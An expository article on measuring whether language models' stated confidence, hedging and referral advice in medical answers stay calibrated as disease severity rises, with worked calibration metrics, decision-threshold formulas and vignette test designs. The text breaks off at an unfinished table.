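# Do Language Models' Confidence and Hedging in Medical Answers Hold Steady as Disease Severity Changes?

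## Calibration, hedging and disease severity

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions for patients and clinicians. A model may state its confidence as a percentage when a user asks for one, but more often it expresses confidence through wording, such as "this is" or "this could be". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model can be well calibrated on average over thousands of medical questions and still be overconfident about one kind of disease. This section examines whether a model's confidence is as reliable for dangerous diseases as for mild ones, and whether its advice becomes more urgent when it should.

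Suppose two people in their sixties each ask a chatbot whether a brown, warty patch of skin is anything to worry about. One says the patch, on the scalp, has looked the same for years. This person has a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that is very common after the age of 50. The other mentions that the patch has grown since the spring and darkened on one side, and has a melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill.

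Doctors also confuse melanoma with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. Both can be brown or black and appear anywhere on the body, according to the Cleveland Clinic. *Verrucous Melanoma of the Scalp Initially Misdiagnosed as Seborrheic Keratosis* (Kerouach, Hali and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman whose general practitioner mistook a warty melanoma for a seborrheic keratosis two months before a hospital biopsy identified it. When a growth looks like skin cancer, only examining it under a microscope can show whether it is, according to the American Academy of Dermatology's *Seborrheic keratoses*. Neither reply should therefore present its diagnosis as certain.

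The two replies should differ in their advice. British general practitioners have a checklist for pigmented lesions, described by Cancer Research UK. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each; a diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each; and a suspicious lesion with three points or more calls for urgent referral. The second patient's two extra details score four points, while nothing in the first patient's message scores. The first patient can reasonably be told that most such growths need no treatment, and which changes should send anyone to a dermatologist. The American Academy of Dermatology includes quick growth, turning black, itching and bleeding among these changes. The second patient needs to be told that a doctor must look at the patch soon.

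All of this depends on what the patients wrote. If the second patient had left out the growth and the darker side, the two messages would have matched, and a chatbot would have had no reason to answer them differently, whatever a biopsy later showed.

### Confidence, hedges and advice

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adopts the definition that a model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the percentage of its answers that are right equals that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 95% are right, it is underconfident. The definition applies to groups of answers, so it cannot establish whether one answer to one patient deserved 80% confidence. Calibration also doesn't measure skill. A poor diagnostician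 who claims 50% confidence every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between being right and knowing that you are right.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A model that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly, because anyone who knew the pattern could pick out the errors. But a patient who sees a single "95%" doesn't know the pattern and will be badly misled.

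Patients seldom see confidence expressed as a number. Instead, they read hedges, the words that mark a particular claim as uncertain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, give "may" and "cannot rule out" as typical cues in clinical notes. Their example of a hedging edit is a doctor changing "has viral infection" to "likely has viral infection". The added word changes how much weight a reader should put on that claim.

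A generic disclaimer has no such target. "I am not a doctor" is equally true of a chatbot's best and worst answers, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. In *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patient conversations about photographs of skin lesions, stock disclaimers earn little credit, and a reply scores higher if it specifies, for instance, which feature of the lesion is unclear in the photograph. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that hedging also provides no useful signal if a model hedges every response.

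What the patient should do next is a separate matter from how sure the model is. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, arrange replies on a ladder of five steps:

1. no disclaimer at all ("You may try resting at home");
2. a general disclaimer;
3. a conditional referral, which sends the patient to a doctor only if the symptoms persist, worsen or multiply;
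4. a plain instruction to make an appointment;
5. an instruction to seek help urgently.

The ladder is useful for sorting replies by how firmly they refer patients to a professional. It is less suited to measuring calibration because it combines disclaimers and referrals. For example, "This is certainly a melanoma, see a dermatologist this week" contains no hedge but ranks high, above the much more uncertain "it might be several things, see someone if it grows," which ranks in the middle.

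Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, call it under-triage when an urgent condition is treated as less urgent than it is, and over-triage when a patient is sent to a higher level of care than the case needs. A chatbot would under-triage the second patient by telling them to watch the patch for six months, and over-triage the first by sending them to an emergency department that night. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, observe that under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly increases the use of health services.

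### Three scores and ten answers

The commonest summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

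Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the size of that set, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence of its answers. A score of zero is perfect. The evaluator chooses the number of bins $M$; *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses 15 of equal width.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

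$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are again better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. A second version of the score, for multiple-choice questions, sums the squared distances over all the options. It runs from 0 to 2, and an even guess among four options scores 0.75, so published Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

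AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes, and the model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

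Suppose a model answers ten questions about skin lesions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five with 60% confidence, of which two are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first group (90% against 80%) and 20 points in the second (60% against 40%). Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, while the two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. These add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten answers gives a score of 0.225. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

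Two changes to the stated confidence, with the answers themselves left alone, bring out what each score responds to.

| Confidence stated in the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in five, 60% in five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 75% in five, 45% in five | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.71 |
| 60% in all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering every confidence figure by 15 points removes most of the overconfidence but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. In the last row, the model assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is perfect because six of the ten answers are right, but patients can't use its confidence to tell which answers to doubt. Its Brier score is the worst of the three rows. ECE also depends on the bins. If the evaluator puts all ten answers of the middle row into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, and ECE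 falls from 0.05 to zero.

### Severity apart from its companions

Severity here means how much harm a disease will do if it is present and handled badly, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* (Solberg, Barra and colleagues, 2023) reviews accounts that tie severity to need, lost well-being and death, and finds that none captures it alone. Because our definition assumes the disease is present, severity does not depend on probability. Melanoma is severe even in a patient who has a 5% chance of having it. The definition also separates severity from the stakes, meaning the harm a wrong answer would do in a given case, which depend on what the patient would do with the answer.

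Severity tends to occur alongside other features of a case, and the one people most easily mistake for it is acuity, or how soon the patient needs care. Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre (2015), in *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department*, complain that emergency medicine often treats the two as interchangeable. They write that a patient with metastatic cancer is severely ill, but the urgent case is the patient with facial angioedema, a sudden swelling that can block the airway. Solberg and colleagues describe amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal wasting of the nerves that control movement, as very severe but not urgent, and a dangerously cold finger as urgent but not severe. They add that stroke has become more urgent since doctors gained drugs to treat the clot, though arguably no more severe. Acuity therefore depends on both the disease and what medicine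 can do in time.

Skin cancer shows the gap between severity and acuity. Macmillan Cancer Support's *Skin cancer referral guidelines* divide referrals into routine, urgent (within two weeks) and very urgent (within 48 hours). Suspected melanoma calls for an urgent referral, while Primary Care Notebook gives routine referral as the usual course for suspected basal cell carcinoma, a slower-growing cancer. Ramaswamy and colleagues use a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. A two-week appointment for a potentially fatal cancer falls on the second-lowest level. A test built on such a scale measures acuity, so its results bear on severity only indirectly.

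Diagnostic difficulty can also vary independently of severity. Most seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths, are easy to identify, but many look like melanoma, according to Braun, Ludwig and Marghoob (2017) in *Differential Diagnosis of Seborrheic Keratosis*. *When Seborrheic Keratosis Is Wearing a Mask* (Sousa, Podlipnik and colleagues, 2020) describes a 72-year-old man with a previous melanoma and a new plaque in four colours. His dermatologists suspected that a cancer had merged with a harmless growth, but when they removed the plaque, they found only a seborrheic keratosis. Conversely, no expertise is needed to see that a mole calls for referral if it has changed in size and is irregular in both shape and colour, which scores six points on the British checklist.

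Rarity is a third factor, alongside severity and difficulty. Basal cell carcinoma is the most common cancer in humans, and although it seldom kills, *Cutaneous Cancer Trends in Spain* reports that delay can let it destroy tissue and disfigure the patient. Most family doctors, however, will never knowingly see a trichofolliculoma, a harmless tumour of the hair follicle. Xenochristou and colleagues class trichofolliculoma as rare and melanoma as common, and by rare they mean that recognising the condition takes a specialist. That definition is understandable, but it makes rarity partly a measure of difficulty, so the two are harder to separate. The warty melanoma that Kerouach and colleagues describe is severe, rare and difficult to diagnose, so if a model were overconfident about it, that failure alone would not show which of the three was responsible.

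Messages about the same illness can contain different amounts of information. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their 30 clinical scenarios twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. In one scenario, a 24-year-old man has had a sore throat for three days, and the fuller version adds a negative test for streptococcus and a normal white cell count. His illness is equally mild in both versions, but a model has better grounds for confidence in the fuller one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, such as too little context, from uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. More training can reduce only the second kind. When context is missing, a chatbot can ask the patient for more details.

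### Two questions about severity

An overall calibration score cannot show whether a model's confidence stays accurate as severity rises. The model in the earlier example claimed 60% confidence in all ten answers, got six right and had a perfect ECE of zero. If five of the lesions were benign and five malignant, it could have been right about all five benign lesions and only one malignant one. Its stated confidence would then be 40 points too low for the benign lesions and 40 points too high for the malignant ones. Boie and colleagues warn that pooled figures can hide differences of this kind between medical specialties, and the same arithmetic applies to severity.

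Advice should change with the care that the patient needs, as clinicians judge it. A model can do well on confidence and still give poor advice, because the same confidence can call for different advice when the disease that the model may have missed is worse. A chatbot could tell the second patient, with perfect calibration, that the patch is 80% likely to be harmless, and then suggest waiting to see whether it grows. Another could be far too confident that the patch is benign but still insist on an appointment within two weeks, which would make it more likely that the melanoma is treated in time.

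## What should change and what should not when a disease is worse

Researchers might call a chatbot "stable" if its average confidence, its wording, the action it recommends, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy is the same for a harmless growth as for a melanoma. Of these, only the match between confidence and accuracy should always stay the same.

| What might stay the same | What should happen as the disease gets worse |
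|---|---|
| Calibration | It should hold in every severity stratum, meaning each group of cases that share one severity level |
| Average confidence | It should follow the evidence, so it may rise, fall or stay level |
| Wording | Equal probabilities should get equal hedges, but the account of the consequences should change |
| Recommended action | It should change when higher stakes bring the threshold for acting below the probability of disease |

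A disease's severity is not evidence about the diagnosis. Melanoma can kill, but that doesn't make a particular patch more or less likely to be melanoma. Average confidence still need not stay level as severity changes, because severe diseases may also be rarer or harder to recognise than mild ones, and a good model should then be less confident about them. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested a small OpenAI model on 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model's average confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when the evidence was evenly balanced and some of it was missing. The study varied the evidence but not the severity, so it shows only that a model's confidence can fall when the evidence is weaker, as it should.

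Hedges should also follow the probability. If "unlikely" meant 10% for a wart and 2% for a melanoma, patients could not tell which probability was meant. In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people already varied widely in how they interpreted such words, with averages of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely". The reviewers analysed mild and severe outcomes separately because they thought readers might interpret the same word differently for each. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to hedge words than people do. A patient who reads that melanoma is "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model estimated, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

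### Calibration within each stratum

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients, states 80% confidence every time, and is right in 85% of the 900 mild cases and 35% of the 100 severe ones.

| Stratum | Cases | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 80% | 765 | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Severe | 100 | 80% | 35 | 35% | 45 points too high |
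| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% | none |

The model's expected calibration error over the whole set is zero because underconfidence of 5 points in 900 cases cancels overconfidence of 45 points in the 100 severe ones. The rarer the severe cases, the larger the error that slight underconfidence elsewhere can hide. This result also depends on the case mix. If half the patients had severe conditions, overall accuracy would be 60%, and the same model would be overconfident by 20 points.

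Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to "severe", "skin disease" and "over 60" at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models because a model could be underconfident about state capitals and overconfident about academic citations, yet appear calibrated on average.

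Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error within a group $g$ as

$$K_2(f,g) = \sum_{v} \Pr[f(x)=v \mid g(x)=1]\,\bigl(v - \mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)=v,\ g(x)=1]\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the confidence in answer $x$, $v$ runs over the confidence levels the predictor uses, $g(x)=1$ means the answer belongs to the group, and $y$ is the outcome, scored 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. The example has only one confidence level, so the error is 0.45² = 0.2025 in the severe stratum and 0.05² = 0.0025 in the mild one.

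Their standard procedure for repairing a predictor finds the group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by its share of all cases, and replaces the stated confidence with the observed accuracy. It would start with the severe stratum (0.1 × 0.2025 = 0.02025) and lower its confidence to 35%, then raise the mild stratum to 85%. The first correction would reduce the Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.140, and the second would reduce it to 0.138. The diagnoses would not improve, and the model would still be wrong on 65 of the 100 severe cases, but readers could now tell from its confidence that a diagnosis in a severe case is likely to be wrong.

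However, a model can pass a test of multicalibration and still be very overconfident. The definition that Fedorova and colleagues use allows an error of up to $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the cases, where the evaluator chooses $\alpha$, so smaller groups get more leeway. With $\alpha$ set at 0.025, the limit for the severe stratum is 0.25, and a model that is overconfident by 45 points passes. An evaluator concerned with dangerous diseases should report the gap in each stratum, not just whether the model passed.

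Fedorova and colleagues found errors cancelling in this way among answers about computer security to which a predictor had assigned 70–80% confidence. Overall, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, against 90.6% for the rest, while average confidence was about 76% in both groups. This happened even though the researchers had already calibrated the predictor by topic. Similarly, calibrating a medical model by specialty would not guarantee that it was calibrated by severity.

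Nazzal found a similar concentration of errors in a medical setting. The model was right in 93.5% of the cases that had a correct answer, but its confidence averaged 78.4%, so overall it was underconfident. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, and its confidence averaged 73%. Those nine trials came from three patient descriptions, each presented in three formats, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The groups also differed in evidence, not severity. Direct evidence on severity is scarcer, although *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on an offline diagnostic system, reports that calibration was worst for critical conditions.

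Sorting cases by severity can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same description of a brown patch, and biopsies later show that 90 have a harmless growth and 10 have a melanoma. A chatbot that tells all 100 it is 90% confident the patch is harmless is perfectly calibrated. But an evaluator who scored the 10 melanomas separately would find 90% confidence and no correct answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with two cities, one with an 80% chance of rain each day and the other with a 20% chance. The mayor of the rainier city could complain that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on days that turned out sunny, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

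Statisticians know a version of this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to compare a forecast that made the best use of the available information with one that was deliberately biased upwards. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecast and 2.51 for the biased one. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster have an incentive to exaggerate its probability.

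An evaluator should therefore define severity groups using information available to the model, such as whether a lesion has grown and darkened or has not changed in years. The 45-point gap in the earlier example is a fault in the model's confidence only if the messages contained information that distinguished the severe cases from the mild ones. Another sound check is to collect every case in which the model gave melanoma a 10% probability, regardless of the biopsy result, and see whether about one in ten were melanoma.

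### When the action should change

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out in 1975 how the costs of the two possible mistakes should enter a medical decision. Let $p$ be the probability of disease, $C_N$ the cost of a needless referral and $C_M$ the cost of a missed case. Each cost is the difference between the wrong choice and the right one for that patient, and can include money, pain, worry and lost years of life. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and not referring is a mistake with probability $p$. Referral is therefore the better choice when

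$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_N, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_N}{C_N + C_M}$$

Take a patient with a 10% probability of disease, and count a needless referral as one unit of cost.

| Cost of needless referral : missed case | Threshold | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 | Refer |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | Do not refer yet |

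A model can correctly give both patients the same probability, but it should give them different advice. It should tell the first that they need an appointment, and it can reasonably tell the second which changes would justify one.

Advice need not differ every time the stakes do. At a probability of 30%, both patients should see a doctor, and at 0.5% neither needs to. The difference in stakes changes the decision only when the probability is between 1% and 20%. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and action, which a doctor either takes or doesn't. Unchanged advice is therefore a failure only if the probability lies between the two thresholds, and a test whose cases all lie outside that range cannot detect this failure.

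Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, rearrange the formula for doctors who cannot put figures on the harms. At a given probability $p$, treatment is worthwhile if missing a case is at least $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as treating needlessly. They consider a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if failing to treat were at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They judge that it isn't, and recommend waiting.

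Health services set such thresholds too. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, generally recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer when the probability that symptoms come from cancer is at least 3%, with some exceptions. Few of its earlier recommendations applied to probabilities below 5%. Its guideline group chose 3% after considering the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral, compared with 19 times for a 5% threshold.

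Severity affects the threshold only through what action can achieve. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold for treatment as

$$P_t = \frac{RV_H \cdot H_{rx}}{RRR \cdot M}$$

where $M$ is the harm from the untreated disease, $RRR$ the share of it that treatment prevents, $H_{rx}$ the harm from the treatment, and $RV_H$ the weight the patient gives to treatment harm relative to disease harm. Suppose the patient weighs the two equally, and a treatment that seriously harms 1% of patients prevents half of the disease's harm. If the untreated disease seriously harms 10% of those who have it, the threshold is 20%. If it harms 50%, the threshold falls to 4%. But if treatment for the more harmful disease prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be back at 20%. A patient who dreaded the treatment twice as much as the disease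 would have twice the threshold in each case. This is why advice should follow the stakes, which usually but not always rise with severity.

Many decisions also have a middle option. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. For a suspicious patch of skin, the middle option is an examination and perhaps a biopsy. This is far less burdensome than treatment for melanoma, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of melanoma.

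Whether to name a diagnosis at all is a separate decision, and a model should need more confidence to name one when the stakes are higher. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) awards one point for a right answer, deducts $L_i$ points for a wrong answer to question $i$, and deducts $C_R$ points for refusing a question that has an answer. Under this scoring, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least $(L_i - C_R)/(1 + L_i)$. With $C_R$ at 2, the paper's main setting, the model needs 50% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 5 points and 94% when it is 50 points. So as a disease becomes more dangerous to miss, a chatbot should need more confidence to tell a patient that a patch is harmless, and less suspicion to send the patient to a doctor.

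Neither rule works if the probabilities are wrong. A model that estimates a 0.5% chance of melanoma when the true chance is 10% will advise waiting even with a threshold of 1%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found this kind of failure when models chose which tasks to take on. Their choices made sense given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. A model can also have good probabilities and fail to act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that neither confidence nor the decision to answer changed significantly as the penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 to 100. Confidence should have stayed steady, because a penalty is not evidence about the answer, but the decision to answer should have changed.

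### Whether a cautious model should inflate its probabilities

A model could also be cautious by overstating the risk. If missing a melanoma is much worse than wasting an appointment, perhaps a chatbot that estimates a 10% risk should tell the patient 30%, which is harder to ignore. Doctors may already do something similar. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a survey of 553 practitioners, found that they overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times.

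Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of these practitioners may have reported how ready they were to act rather than how likely they thought the disease was. If so, dividing their reported odds by the true odds shows how much worse they considered a missed case than needless treatment. A doctor who thought it 16 times worse would turn a true probability of 10% into a reported 64%. The survey answers imply ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. Nixon and colleagues find these ratios plausible, partly because earlier research on doctors' attitudes to pneumonia gives a ratio of 14.7, but they have not tested the explanation in clinical practice.

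Psychologists have seen similar behaviour outside medicine. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) found that participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad, even when they saw an explicit display of its probability. The researchers attribute this to the unequal consequences of guessing too low and too high, not to a built-in bias in how people judge probability.

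Inflating the probability of a serious disease counts the harm of missing it twice. The 1% threshold already reflects the belief that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless referral. If the model also multiplied the odds of disease by 99, it would refer patients whose true risk was about 1 in 10,000. Even doubling a 2% risk of cancer to 4% would put the patient over NICE's 3% threshold, although the guideline group had already weighed the consequences when setting it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about a related form of double counting, in which the outcome that makes a disease serious is also part of its definition. In their decision model, the probability of a disease and the value of its outcomes must be independent. A language model that raises the probability because the outcome is bad violates this condition.

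An inflated figure is also of little use for any other decision. The same patient may have to decide whether to see a dermatologist, have a biopsy or undergo surgery, and each choice has its own potential harms and its own threshold. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained simple statistical models to estimate the risk of cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, a fifth of which were malignant. With a cutoff of 50%, the models identified only about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing the training data so that malignant tumours were as common as benign ones raised this to roughly 70%, but so did lowering the cutoff to 19% without rebalancing. The rebalanced models strongly overestimated the risk of cancer and were no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.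 With cutoffs of 30% or higher, using them to select women for treatment was worse than treating nobody. The choice between distorting the probability and moving the threshold is the same for language models and disease severity, although this study used simpler models and corrected for rarity.

People seem to distort probability estimates most when a decision is close. Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, asked volunteers to imagine a serious illness and estimate the chance that a treatment would work, either before or after they learned the diagnosis. When the diagnosis made treatment an obvious choice, the order made no difference. When the choice was close, those who already knew the diagnosis shifted their estimates towards the option they preferred. Accuracy matters most in close decisions, because a small error can put the patient on the wrong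 side of the threshold for treatment.

Raising a probability that has proved too low is calibration, not exaggeration. If a model gives patients a 5% chance of melanoma and 10% of them turn out to have it, the figure should be 10%. The case for inflating the figure further is stronger when a chatbot can only advise, since a patient who reads "10%" may do nothing, but the chatbot can make the danger clear without changing the number. It can say that there is about a one in ten chance of melanoma, that melanoma can spread if untreated, and that a doctor should look at the patch within two weeks.

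## How to vary severity in a test

To test whether calibration holds as diseases get worse, an evaluator needs mild and severe cases that are otherwise alike. The evaluator can sort existing cases by severity, write pairs of cases that differ in a few dangerous findings, or vary severity and the quality of the evidence independently. More control makes it easier to attribute a difference in calibration to severity, but it also makes the cases less like what patients really write.

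| Design | What differs between mild and severe cases | What a difference in calibration can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted existing cases | Severity and whatever tends to accompany it | One group has worse calibration, for unknown reasons |
| Paired vignettes | The findings that make the illness serious | Those findings caused it, through severity, acuity or an easier diagnosis |
| Factorial design | Severity, at matched levels of evidence and completeness | Severity, or the acuity that rises with it, caused it |

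### Sorting existing cases

The evaluator starts with cases whose diagnoses are known. Clinicians grade the severity of each case, and the evaluator compares the model's calibration across the grades. The clinicians should see only what the model will see, without later information such as a biopsy result.

Each severity grade needs a written definition. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models graded the clinical importance of facts in medical notes. Two models without a rubric had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and the facts also differed between the two comparisons. An independent clinician who applied the rubric blind gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three.

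Sorting cases by severity takes little work and uses realistic cases, so it is a good way to detect a problem, but it does not explain the problem well. The skin conversations in Xenochristou and colleagues' study cover 90 benign and 65 malignant lesions, and rare conditions received lower safety scores in both groups. An evaluator could compare only common lesions, or adjust statistically for rarity and photograph quality, but neither method accounts for unrecorded differences.

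### A pair of vignettes

A paired design describes the same patient twice and changes only the findings that make the illness serious. Both versions of this example begin:

> I'm 47 and work in a warehouse. I hurt my lower back lifting a box ten days ago, and the pain runs down the back of my left leg to my foot. Ibuprofen helps a little.

| Version | Next sentence | Reference diagnosis | Appropriate advice |
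|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | I am passing urine as easily as ever, and I can feel normally when I wipe. | Sciatica, pain from an irritated nerve in the lower back | Keep active, take pain relief, and get emergency help if numbness or bladder trouble develops |
| Severe | Since this morning I have struggled to pass urine, and I feel numb when I wipe. | Cauda equina syndrome, compression of the nerves at the base of the spine | Go to an emergency department now |

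Both versions end with the same question about what the problem is most likely to be and what to do. Sciatica usually gets better without surgery, while untreated cauda equina syndrome can permanently damage bladder and bowel control. The two changed sentences are both 16 words long and cover the same topics, so the versions don't differ in length or in whether they mention urine.

Someone other than the writer should check each edit. Fox and colleagues tried to delete facts completely from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, first listed the elements each vignette had to contain, then checked the text against the list. Even careful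 rewording can change how urgent a case sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a physician compare 60 rewritten triage vignettes with the originals, without seeing any model's answers. The physician rejected eight, four of them because the rewriting had softened signs of urgency.

If the model's answers differ consistently between the two versions, the changed sentence must be the cause. One pair is weak evidence about severity in general, because the model may just be more accurate about sciatica than about cauda equina syndrome. An evaluator needs many pairs from many parts of medicine.

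### When a red flag makes the diagnosis easier

Numbness and difficulty urinating are red flags, which are findings that suggest a dangerous disease. They make the back-pain case more severe, but they are also textbook signs of cauda equina syndrome. The mild version has no equally distinctive clue, so the cause could still be a strained muscle or a worn joint. A model could therefore be more accurate and more confident in the severe version because the diagnosis is easier, which could hide any harm that severity does to calibration.

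Rating each finding separately is one way to detect whether a test confuses severity with ease of diagnosis. *BayesBench* (2026) classifies a finding as alarming, neutral or reassuring according to how it would affect a triage clinician who heard nothing else. An evaluator could also rate how strongly the finding favours one diagnosis. "I feel numb when I wipe" would score high on both ratings, so it cannot separate the effect of severity from that of ease of diagnosis.

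There are two ways to vary severity while keeping the diagnosis about equally difficult. The evaluator can ask a separate group of physicians to diagnose every vignette, and keep only the pairs in which about the same share of them reach the reference diagnosis for each version. The evaluator can also use the same diagnosis in both versions. For example, shingles usually causes a band of blisters on one side of the body. A patient could describe this rash on the chest or around one eye, where it can damage sight. The diagnosis is about equally easy in both places, but the possible harm is much greater near the eye.

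Urgency is harder to hold constant, because shingles near the eye is more serious than shingles elsewhere and also needs faster treatment. Some pairs should therefore raise severity much more than urgency, for example by replacing a harmless growth with a suspected melanoma.

### Crossing severity with the evidence

A factorial design includes every combination of the features under study. With two levels each of severity, strength of evidence and completeness, each patient yields 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes. In a severe case with weaker evidence, the back-pain patient might report passing urine less often and a slight tingling instead of numbness. An incomplete version might omit the patient's age, the lifting injury and the response to ibuprofen. It should keep the sentence about urine and numbness, because without it the mild and severe versions would be identical.

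Suppose a test produced these gaps between average confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
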